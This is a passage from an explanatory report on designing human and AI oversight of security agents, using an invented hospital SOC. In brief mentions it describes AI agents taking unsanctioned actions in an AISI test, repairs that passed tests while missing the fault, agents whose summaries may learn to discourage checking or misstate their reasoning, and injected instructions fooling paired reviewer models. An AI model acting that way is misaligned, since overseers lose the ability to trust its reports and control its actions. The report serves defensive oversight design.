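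Attacks were also far more common in Tsegai and colleagues' test than in the SOC that Yang and colleagues measured, where they caused about 0.01% of alerts. If the invented hospital group had that share of attack alerts and its system had AIDA's miss rate, the system would wrongly close an attack alert about once every nine months, among more than 300,000 alerts closed correctly. At a miss rate of 40.4%, this would happen about every three weeks, with roughly 25,000 closed alerts to search through.

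No team could read all of those, so Bono's advice to leave the cleared cases alone fits ordinary SOC alerts better than phishing reports. In the phishing example, about one cleared email in 37 was malicious, which is enough for a person to find some. The hospital group could sensibly have people review cleared phishing reports but check only a sample of its other closed alerts.

### A contest with no people allowed

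In one case, AI systems did security work for days without any human reviewer. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. Human interaction was strictly prohibited, according to Trail of Bits (2025), which came second. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not touch their systems after deploying them.

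The final ran for about 143 hours with seven teams. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the organisers' 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. On average, they submitted a repair in 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25.

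Working without people was acceptable here because a mistake could do very little damage. The systems worked in what Axios described as a sandboxed environment, so no hospital or power company was running the software they changed. A team lost points for a bad repair. The systems could also check that a repaired program still ran and that the input that used to crash it no longer did. After the contest, but before anything reached the public, the organisers checked the repairs by hand, and the real flaws went through coordinated disclosure to the people who maintain the software.

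Manual checking mattered because automatic tests let many bad repairs through. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% to 21% of the repairs from two of the more accurate systems were wrong. Claude Code, one of two simpler AI tools they tried on the same flaws, produced repairs for 53 flaws that passed every automatic test, but experts judged the repairs for 20 of those flaws wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. Another fixed an image program's crash but gave the edges of its pictures the wrong colours.

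A hospital could adopt this arrangement by letting an agent write and test repairs overnight on a separate copy of its software, then having a person read each one before it reaches a live server. Zhang and colleagues' experts spent one person-week reading Claude Code's repairs, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw.

The contest also showed what can happen when nobody is available to restart the AI. One team's system stopped working when its central computer ran out of memory. Two others, including the runner-up's, scored little after the early phases, probably because one very large program filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to this kind of failure, not to differences in skill. The teams lost only points and prize money, but a similar failure at a hospital would disable part of its defence until somebody noticed. Even a task that needs no human approval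 therefore needs someone on call who can tell that the system has stopped and get it running again.

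## Give the remaining reviewers what they need to disagree

A reviewer can catch an AI's mistake only by disagreeing with it. In the phishing trial, professional analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict accepted it 46% of the time. Experiments in other fields help explain why people accept bad advice and which working conditions make it easier to reject.

### Why a lone reviewer drifts into agreement

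The largest of these experiments tested how much automation bias varies with small changes to a task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report*.

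Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The second group objected less often, so they let more errors through but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Extra work therefore discourages people from objecting, but only a little. A SOC creates the same incentive when refusing a request requires a written reason and approving it takes one click. It would be better to ask for a short reason for both.

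People's attitudes mattered more. Those who had said in an earlier survey that they liked AI and automation missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although it was only £0.75.

Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person had a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. When the AI was wrong, the public switched to its answer in 18.2% of trials and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

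The cadets' military and AI training might explain the gap, but so might the kind of person who gets into West Point, and the study can't separate the two. The public also took the test three years earlier and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all the easier trials with AI advice. The advice was correct in only about half of those trials, so people would have had to reject about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to accept. The count probably includes people who had already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

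*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments, an expert who had given a correct answer alone gave a wrong one after seeing an incorrect estimate from the AI.

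In their final answers, the experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one. That may be reasonable, since averaging two independent estimates often is, but it is a problem that they relied on the AI even more when they had little time. Time pressure made the errors from abandoning correct answers larger, but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

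Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens when someone approves requests all day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

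Anthropic used the study to justify replacing these approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an analyst protecting a hospital. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% should worry anyone who plans to send one analyst dozens of requests per shift. Real users approve 97% of such requests, and 62% have switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

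Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add loss of practice to these causes and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They also hypothesize a feedback loop. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, an agent trained on those approvals may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking. Theirs is a position paper with no experiment of its own.

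However, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies reporting automation bias had used online workers with no stake in the tasks. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. Bono's analysts and Rosbach's pathologists were professionals and still showed some bias, so expertise probably reduces the problem without removing it. People can also stop serious harm. When AI agents took unsanctioned actions during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, a human reviewer refused the most serious one, and AISI's *Incident Report* credits human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

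### A six-hour review budget

The invented hospital group's AI proposes 240 containment actions a day. Suppose it gathers the evidence in advance, so that a competent analyst needs five minutes to review each action instead of the ten assumed earlier. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours a day. If the group can spare only six hours, each action gets 90 seconds.

The group could instead keep the five minutes and review 72 requests each day, leaving 168 undecided. After a week, the backlog would be 1,176 requests, most of them about attacks that had already succeeded or turned out to be harmless. Approving the other 168 unread would avoid the backlog, but if the group chose the 72 at random, it would catch only 30% of the errors that a full review would catch. Hurried reviews of every request might catch more errors, as long as the shorter time cut the catch rate by less than 70%.

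A better solution is to take requests out of the queue according to how much harm a mistake would do. The table applies the earlier sorting rule to an invented mix of requests.

| Request | Per day | Who decides | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an outside address for a limited time | 100 | The AI, at L3 | None |
| Isolate an office laptop, up to a fixed number per incident | 80 | The AI, at L3 | None |
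| Keep a staff account locked after a short automatic lock | 30 | A person | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Isolate a server or a ward's shared computer | 20 | A person | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Delete emails or kill a program | 10 | A person | 50 minutes |

The 60 remaining requests take five hours to review. The sixth hour is enough to check 12 of the 180 automatic actions, or one in 15, after they have been carried out. A person still reviews the requests that account for most of the possible harm, because at the invented prices used earlier, one wrong isolation of the patient-records server costs as much as 500 wrong laptop isolations.

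The smaller queue also moves faster. Suppose one analyst is always available, requests arrive at random, and each review takes exactly five minutes. If *u* is the share of the analyst's time that reviews take up, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before a review starts as

5*u* ÷ 2(1 − *u*) minutes.

With 240 requests a day, *u* is 20 ÷ 24, or 0.83, and the average wait is 12.5 minutes. With 60 requests, *u* is 0.21 and the wait is about 40 seconds. Real attacks produce bursts of requests, so actual waits would be longer in both cases. Even when the work totals six hours a day, somebody has to be available around the clock, doing other work they can interrupt.

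Ghanem predicts that, at high volume, letting the AI act within limits and checking a sample of its actions would catch more errors than having people approve every one. No experiment has tested this directly. Some indirect support comes from Anthropic's users, who reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They evidently don't approve everything by reflex, though they may reject many plans as a matter of taste rather than safety. The group should watch the median review time and, if it falls well below five minutes, take more requests out of the queue or add reviewers.

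### A judgement of the reviewer's own

Five minutes won't help much if the analyst spends them reading the AI's argument. Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, as do Mitchell and colleagues. The record also lets the organisation check how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the AI's verdict, and whether they were right to.

The evidence for having reviewers judge first is promising but incomplete. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs of this kind reduced over-reliance, but still lists the effect of the order on a security reviewer's independence as a hypothesis. Judging first gives people an answer to defend, but they don't always keep to it. Kahn's participants all answered before they saw any advice, and members of the public still switched to the AI's answer in nearly a fifth of the trials where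 the AI was wrong.

In containment, the AI's verdict is also hard to hide. An analyst who opens a queue of proposed isolations already knows that the AI classified each case as an attack. The hospital group could mix in alerts that the AI had dismissed and ask the analyst whether each one is an attack and what to do about it. Adding 12 dismissed alerts a day would take another hour. The analyst would also have to do some of the reading that the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that make them think first. The group might therefore use this method only for servers and account suspensions, where there is time and a mistake could do serious harm.

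To form a separate judgement, the analyst needs evidence from outside the AI's account. That means opening the original log or email, or ringing the ward to ask what the machine was doing. An agent's summary may leave out a search it failed to run, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove its actions. This checking takes time, and analysts must keep their own logins to the systems the agent searches, which increases the number of people who could leak something.

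Original evidence helps only if the reviewer understands it. All of Beck and colleagues' participants could see the source table. They caught 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A security analyst would probably notice a wrong machine name more easily than a flaw in a plausible argument based on a misunderstanding of the hospital's network.

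Vendors often offer a confidence score to show which cases need a closer look. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, found that badly calibrated scores led to more missed attacks. But their analysts were simulated and escalated only alerts scoring at least 0.7, compared with 0.5 in the baseline, so some increase in misses was inevitable. The AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from bad advice overall but increased false negatives, which in a SOC would be missed attacks. Neither method is a good reason to skip the original evidence.

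### Freedom to refuse and power to stop

An analyst may see that the AI is wrong and still approve its request because refusing causes trouble. If the manager who bought the agent also appraises the analysts and reports the number of attacks "contained", each refusal makes the manager's figures look worse. Ghanem wants reviewers to be separate from the team that builds or operates the AI. Mitchell and colleagues say reviewers shouldn't benefit when the AI's work is approved, and organisations should drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

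A group with 12 analysts can't afford a second round-the-clock team. It could let the analysts on duty do the reviews but have the accountable owner look at disputed refusals and set the reviewers' targets, instead of the agent's manager. This would take some of the owner's time and might slow improvements to the agent, because its manager would learn about errors second-hand. The evidence for separating reviewers from the agent's manager comes mostly from cases such as the Polish employment service, where managers discouraged staff from overriding an algorithm. There seems to be no experiment that measures how much this separation improves a SOC's catch rate.

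When the AI is making the same mistake everywhere, refusing single requests isn't enough, so the supervisor on duty must be able to halt it without asking permission. Ghanem argues that the halt has to work from outside the AI system, because an attacker who has corrupted the model may also have corrupted every check that relies on it. He recommends timing the halt in drills to confirm that it takes effect before harm is done. The case for this is based on reasoning about attackers rather than on trials.

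Stopping the AI also creates more work for staff. When the hospital group's AI stops, people have to handle all 240 daily requests, or ten an hour, if the alerts that prompt them keep coming. At five minutes each, the requests would occupy one analyst for 50 minutes of every hour, and each would take longer than that without the AI to gather evidence. At ten minutes each, they would need nearly two analysts, and only two or three are on duty. A supervisor who knows that colleagues can't cope without the AI will hesitate to stop it. The group should decide in advance which actions people would take over and which could wait, and practise working that way.

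### Keeping the skill to disagree

There is some evidence that people who use AI become less skilled at working without it. The best-known case comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's search found no other direct evidence of such a loss.

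The drop is unlikely to be chance, but it may not all be lost skill, because the patients could have changed too. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives a detection rate of 25.3% for colonoscopies done with the AI, which is also lower than the doctors' rate before they had it. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else had pushed detection down. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the fall was larger in centres with higher starting rates, which they take as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But a centre that starts with an unusually good three months will tend to fall back anyway.

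If the loss is real, scheduling occasional practice without AI may not be enough to preserve a skill. In the later period, the doctors still performed nearly half of the colonoscopies (648 of 1,382) without AI.

Junior analysts may never acquire the skill at all. Many of them learn what normal activity looks like by doing triage, which is also the work that AI takes over first. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital group needs four senior analysts and loses one a year, that a junior takes three years to become senior, and that half leave before then. The group has to hire two juniors a year to replace the seniors it loses. If it stops hiring them because the AI does the triage, nothing seems wrong for three years, because the juniors it already has continue to move up. After that it loses one senior analyst a year, and by the end of the seventh year it has none.

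The hospital could recruit seniors from elsewhere, but not if other hospitals have made the same saving. A good agent might teach juniors faster by explaining each case, so three years would be too long an estimate. But a junior who only reads explanations gets little practice at spotting mistakes in them.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, and training in the kinds of error an AI makes. Two hours of unaided triage a week for each of the hospital group's 12 analysts would take 24 of the team's 480 weekly hours, or 5%. At ten minutes an alert, each analyst would work through 12 alerts a week. They should compare their answers with what each alert turned out to be, since practice without feedback can reinforce bad habits. Ghanem would also measure how many planted errors they find. It is unknown whether two hours is enough,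 and the colonoscopy result is a reason to treat it as a starting point.

Supporters of automation reasonably reply that much routine triage teaches very little after the first few hundred cases, and that an analyst who no longer closes harmless alerts all day can look for the intruders who stay hidden for months. Ghanem argues that relieving reviewers of work they can't handle properly improves the oversight that remains, and the hospital group's queue is an example. Others expect people to adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine gives people a page to judge, whereas an agent gives them actions to authorise in a plan already under way.

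The two positions are compatible if the organisation gives the freed hours to harder work. Letting the AI handle the 180 low-risk requests saves the hospital group 15 hours a day, compared with reviewing everything properly. But the group only had six hours a day for reviewing, so most of that saving is work nobody was going to do. A director who counts it as spare capacity and cuts two posts would remove about 11 hours a day of actual analyst time, including the hours needed for practice, training juniors and reviewing the 60 requests that still need a person.

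## Choose how many people must approve

The invented hospital group has taken 180 of its 240 daily requests out of the queue, which leaves 60 that need a person. It still has to decide whether one approver is enough for each. An approval can fail because the approver makes a mistake, is corrupt, or doesn't answer. Requiring more approvals helps against mistakes and corruption but makes a request more likely to get stuck.

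### What each rule protects against

| Rule | Mistakes by the AI | A corrupt approver | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | No check before the action | Nobody to corrupt, except whoever controls the AI | Never a problem |
| One named person | One check | No protection | Fails when that person is away |
| Two named people | Two checks, if both people look | Abuse takes both of them | Fails when either is away |
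| Any *k* of *n* people | *k* checks, if one refusal ends the request | Abuse takes *k* of them | Fails when more than *n* − *k* are away |

The last row describes a quorum, which is how many of the people entitled to approve an action must do so before it can go ahead. With a quorum of two out of ten, an action can still be approved when eight people are missing, and one corrupt person can't get it through alone.

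A quorum is a poor check on mistakes if a request can be shown to more people until enough of them say yes. Suppose each analyst would wrongly approve a particular bad request 20% of the time, independently of the others. Two analysts chosen in advance would both approve it 4% of the time. If the request stays open until any two of ten have approved it, the chance of approval rises to 62%. One refusal should therefore close the request or send it to the accountable owner.

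### How many people should be entitled to approve

Let *p* be the chance that any one person is corrupt, or that an attacker controls their account. If people are independent, the chance that a group of *n* contains at least two such people is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* − *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1).

The same formula gives the chance of finding two people who answer, if *p* is the chance of reaching each one. The table uses invented values of 1% for corruption and 70% for answering.

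| People entitled to approve | Abuse possible if one approval is enough | Abuse possible if it takes two | Two people answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.01% | 49% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.06% | 92% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 0.15% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 0.27% | 99.87% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.43% | 99.99% |

Requiring a second approval reduces the chance of abuse much more than shrinking the group does. With ten people, a second approval cuts that chance from 9.6% to 0.43%. Going from ten people to four then cuts it to 0.06%, but fewer than two people are available for about one request in twelve. If the hospital group had 50 such requests a year, four would get stuck. With six people, one would get stuck about every two years, which seems acceptable for the sake of keeping the group small.

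Both kinds of independence can fail. A ransomware attack that takes down the phone system makes everyone unreachable at once, however long the list is. Corrupt people can also recruit colleagues, as the ransomware negotiator and his co-worker show. If one in ten corrupt people recruits a colleague, the chance that a group contains two corrupt people rises from 0.43% to about 1.3% with ten people, and from 0.06% to about 0.45% with four. The smaller group is still safer, but most of its risk now comes from recruitment.

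The murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984 is an extreme example. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, the political scientist Scott Sagan says that her security officials responded to death threats by adding guards. One of the new guards was a cousin of her favourite guard, Beant Singh. The two arranged to serve on the same detail and shot her when they were alone with her.

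The hospital group can make this harder by having software pick the two approvers at random from those available. If a corrupt analyst has recruited one colleague in a group of ten, a given request has only a one in 45 chance of going to both of them. They could try again, but each attempt that goes to an honest colleague risks exposing them.

### Why a second check adds less than expected

If an AI errs in 10% of cases and a checker misses 20% of errors in general, more than 2% of cases will usually go wrong unnoticed. Multiplying the two rates assumes that the checker is no worse at catching the AI's errors than any others, but some cases are usually hard for both.

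Ghanem adapts a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 for programs written by separate teams. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the AI errs on case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses an error on that case. Writing E for the average over all cases, the chance that an error escapes both is

E[*b*]E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the simple product. The second, the covariance, is positive when the checker is more likely to miss errors in the cases where the AI is more likely to make them.

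In an invented set of 1,000 cases, 200 are hard. The AI errs on 40% of the hard cases (80 errors) and 2.5% of the easy ones (20 errors). The checker misses 60% of the errors in hard cases (48) and 10% of those in easy ones (2). The AI's overall error rate is still 10% and the checker's miss rate, averaged over all cases, is still 20%, but 50 errors escape instead of 20. The covariance accounts for the extra 30, which is 3% of all cases.

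The coincident-failure ratio is the observed escape rate divided by the rate expected if the AI and the checker failed independently, here 5% ÷ 2%, or 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The highest possible ratio in this example is 5, which would mean the checker misses every error the AI makes. The ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere, so an organisation can estimate it by planting both kinds. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of error, and again whenever either model changes.

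A ratio of 2.5 is plausible for people. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts missed 2.7 times as many of those attacks as analysts who didn't, probably in large part because the verdicts swayed them. A second approver who sees the first one's signature may lose some independence in the same way.

Even a fairly independent second reviewer can do more harm than good in urgent cases. The patient-records server example uses the same invented figures as before, with 70% of alarms real and a wrong isolation costing $150,000. If the first reviewer misses 20% of wrong proposals, those misses cost an average of $9,000 per alarm. A second reviewer with the same miss rate would save $7,200 of that if their errors were independent, or $4,500 at a ratio of 2.5.

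But the second reviewer will also refuse some real alarms. At the earlier rate of 5%, with each refusal costing $360,000 more than the delay would have, these refusals add an average cost of about $12,000 per alarm. The hospital group would lose money on the second reviewer even if the reviewer answered instantly.

Requiring a second approval is easier to justify when a wrong refusal does little harm. If two people must approve deleting old backups and one wrongly refuses, the hospital pays for some extra storage. A second approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo and can wait. These actions are also rare, so staff can more easily find time for the second approval.

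### When more guards mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

Adding backups can fail to make a system safer for three reasons. The first is that the backups may share a weakness. A DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic lines, but all of them ran through the same part of the fuselage, and one accident cut all three. The second is *shirking*, where each person checks less carefully because others will check too. The third is *overcompensation*, where people take more risks because they feel protected, as when drivers with seat belts drive faster.

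Norman adds that conscientious workers will get round a rule that stops them doing their job. In a SOC, an analyst might lend her login to a colleague at 3 a.m. so that an isolation can go ahead. The log would then show two approvals, although one person gave both.

Norman illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. He may be right, but nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

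Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn's reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), showed how much the result depends on that assumption. The table gives the overall effectiveness under Sagan's version and two of Bunn's alternatives, assuming that the defence succeeds if any one guard does.

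| Guards | Each new guard takes 15 points off everyone | Each new guard makes everyone 15% less effective | Each new guard makes everyone 5% less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps in all three versions, and the third is useless or slightly harmful only in Sagan's. Bunn thinks Sagan's version is less plausible, since many facilities employ large numbers of guards and evidently don't find that guards become worthless once there are six. He also notes that nobody had published data on how strong these effects are. Sagan said much the same in 2017, recalling that the exchange had made both men realise how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

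Bunn gives reasons why more guards might help. A group may be too small to use a two-person rule, which handlers of nuclear weapons routinely follow. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. If three attackers face five guards, one traitor among the guards is a disaster, but one among 20 guards probably isn't. Bunn agrees, though, that adding people in a hurry causes problems such as longer shifts and weaker background checks. A hospital group that gave untrained staff approval rights to fill its night rota would have the same problem.

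Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, shared weaknesses could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how many real teams are already so large that adding another person would make them less secure. The case against a third or fourth approver is therefore mostly theoretical, although each one certainly adds delay.

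### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have better data on independence, because they can run programs a million times and count the failures. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs could check each other. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, largely because the programmers made similar mistakes on the same geometric calculations.

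*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write code. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

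Many of the failures came from the same mistake. The programs had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many used the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents, so using a different vendor did not reliably avoid it.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The groups failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for single programs. That is a large gain, but more than half of the single programs' failures came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote can't correct an error that two of the three programs share.

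*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on 224 programming problems with 12 models. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When the same model wrote all five programs, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Asking the model to be more creative made almost no difference.

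No combination beat the best single model. The strongest pair of models reached 97%, while one of the two reached 98% by itself. An organisation choosing between a better model and a second mediocre one should probably test the better model first.

### A second AI as the second checker

Checking someone else's answer is a different task from writing one's own, but language models also tend to share errors when they judge. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence followed from another. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth is

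*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the main test *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. Two judges would be worth 1.4. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, though independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. The best single judge did about as well as the panel, or better, on every dataset.

Human annotators did better by the same measure, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison somewhat favours them, because Kohli defined the right answer as whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the models' "errors" were also probably defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. A SOC would face less of this ambiguity when checking whether a machine name is correct.

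Stronger models may not solve this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on multiple-choice tests and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In that study, two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

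Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar ability. Nogueira and colleagues also compared strong models with weak ones, and the weak ones shared many simple errors that strong models avoid. The hospital group can't tell from either result how much two current models' failures would overlap on its own alerts.

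Models also rate models that resemble them too favorably. In Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama scored higher on questions with known answers (51% against 41%). If a hospital buys an agent and a supposedly independent reviewer built on the same model, the reviewer may overrate the agent's decisions.

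Buying the reviewer from another company is sensible but may achieve little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read the judgements of 15 models from their internal activity and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Errors were less correlated in mixed pairs, where the models came from different families, than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36). But mixed pairs accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, hardly less than the 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

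The covariance formula explains this. Two checkers can share fewer errors if they are more accurate or if their errors are less correlated, and a reviewer from another model family may make less correlated errors but be less accurate. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, so a modest drop in correlation had little effect on them.

How much a second model can add also varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model is wrong at once, because no scheme for choosing among their answers can fix those cases. This happened on 5.2% of questions in a hard mathematics test and on none of 130 graduate-level science questions.

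No comparable measurement seems to exist for SOC decisions. The closest evidence is from the AIDA triage system, whose second and third AI roles removed false alarms but never caught an attack that the first had dismissed. The hospital group could reasonably use a second model instead of a second person to look for mistakes if tests on its own cases show a high catch rate and a ratio near 1. A large model costs little per case and is available at any hour.

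A second model is much weaker protection against malicious people. A corrupt administrator who can change both models' instructions controls both approvals. An outside attacker may also get both approvals, since hidden instructions that fool one model may fool another that reads the same text. For deleting backups, the second approval should therefore come from a person whose account the first approver can't control.

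### A fixed rule as the second checker

A program that follows fixed rules shares no training data with the AI. It can check that the machine named in a request exists, that it isn't on the list of intensive-care equipment, and that a recent backup is intact. But it covers only what somebody thought to write down. For example, a rule can confirm that the hospital owns the X-ray server, but not that a surgeon needs it in the next ten minutes.

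It matters whether the rule acts by itself or passes its findings to an AI. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in code using notes from a program-analysis tool, some of which were false. When a note claimed that a missing safety check was present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes about the same code. When a note claimed that an existing check was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the check in the code.

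Telling the models to be sceptical didn't reliably help. Having models verify each note separately, then showing them which notes had failed, recovered 12 points for one model. For another, the gain was about half as large and could have been chance.

The hospital group should therefore let a fixed rule block an action directly, instead of passing the rule's result to the AI as evidence. For example, a storage system can block the deletion of any backup less than 30 days old, whether the request comes from a tired analyst, a corrupt one or a hijacked agent. The only way left to get round the rule is to change it, so two people should have to approve any change, even if the deletions it allows need only one person's approval.

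## Set limits that can replace approval

The invented hospital group's AI isolates 80 office laptops a day without human approval, or 7,200 in 90 days. Reviewing each isolation for five minutes would take 600 hours. The accountable owner can replace all of those individual approvals with one decision by signing an action envelope.

Unlike an approver, who looks at one case and its evidence, the owner can't see the cases in advance, so the envelope has to limit how much harm a wrong action could do. Ghanem therefore allows an action into the envelope only if someone can reverse it within a time the organisation can tolerate.

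### The parts of an envelope

An envelope starts with narrow permissions. The group's agent may delete files even if it's told not to, but it can't if its account lacks permission to delete them. Permissions can also depend on evidence. The experimental SOC agent that Vallabhaneni and colleagues built can't reach a verdict until it has evidence from at least two sources.

A list of protected systems names the machines the AI may never touch. Such lists go out of date, so Vallabhaneni and colleagues also try each containment action on a simulated copy of the network to catch mistakes such as cutting off the only DNS server, which other machines need to find each other. They measured speed and detection in their experiments but did not test this safeguard.

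Automatic expiry ends an action after a set time unless a person extends it, and a cap limits how many actions the AI may take in an hour. Together they limit how many of the AI's actions can be in effect at once. If the AI may isolate 10 laptops an hour and each isolation lasts 4 hours, it can have at most 40 laptops off the network at once. The system that carries out the isolations should count them, because a faulty AI might miscount.

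Changes to the AI or its detection rules should go to a small group of machines first. The formula used earlier for insider risk gives a group of twenty laptops an 88% chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in ten, but only an 18% chance for a fault that affects one in a hundred, so the caps have to limit the damage from rarer faults.

Rollback means undoing an action. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' agent must write a reversal script for every action it proposes, and an analyst can run the script with one click. But an AI that misunderstands the network may get the reversal script wrong for the same reason, so staff should test rollback on real machines.

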